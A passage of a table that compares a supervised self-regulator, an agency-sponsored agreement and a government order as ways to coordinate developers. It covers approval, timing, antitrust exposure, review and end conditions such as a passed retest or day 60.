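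| Supervised self-regulator | The organisation, subject to the regulator | The regulator | Perhaps years to set up, then same day | Few antitrust suits, if courts infer immunity | Regulator, then a court | Passed retest, day 60 or the regulator |
| Agency-sponsored agreement | The sponsoring agency | Attorney General, after consulting the FTC | Months to prepare, then possibly same day | Suits in which the developers must prove their defence | Apparently none in the statute | Passed retest, day 60, the agency or the Attorney General |
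| Government order | The agency that issues it | Nobody, unless the statute requires it | Days | No antitrust claim for obeying; developers may sue the government | A court | Passed retest, day 60, the agency or a court |
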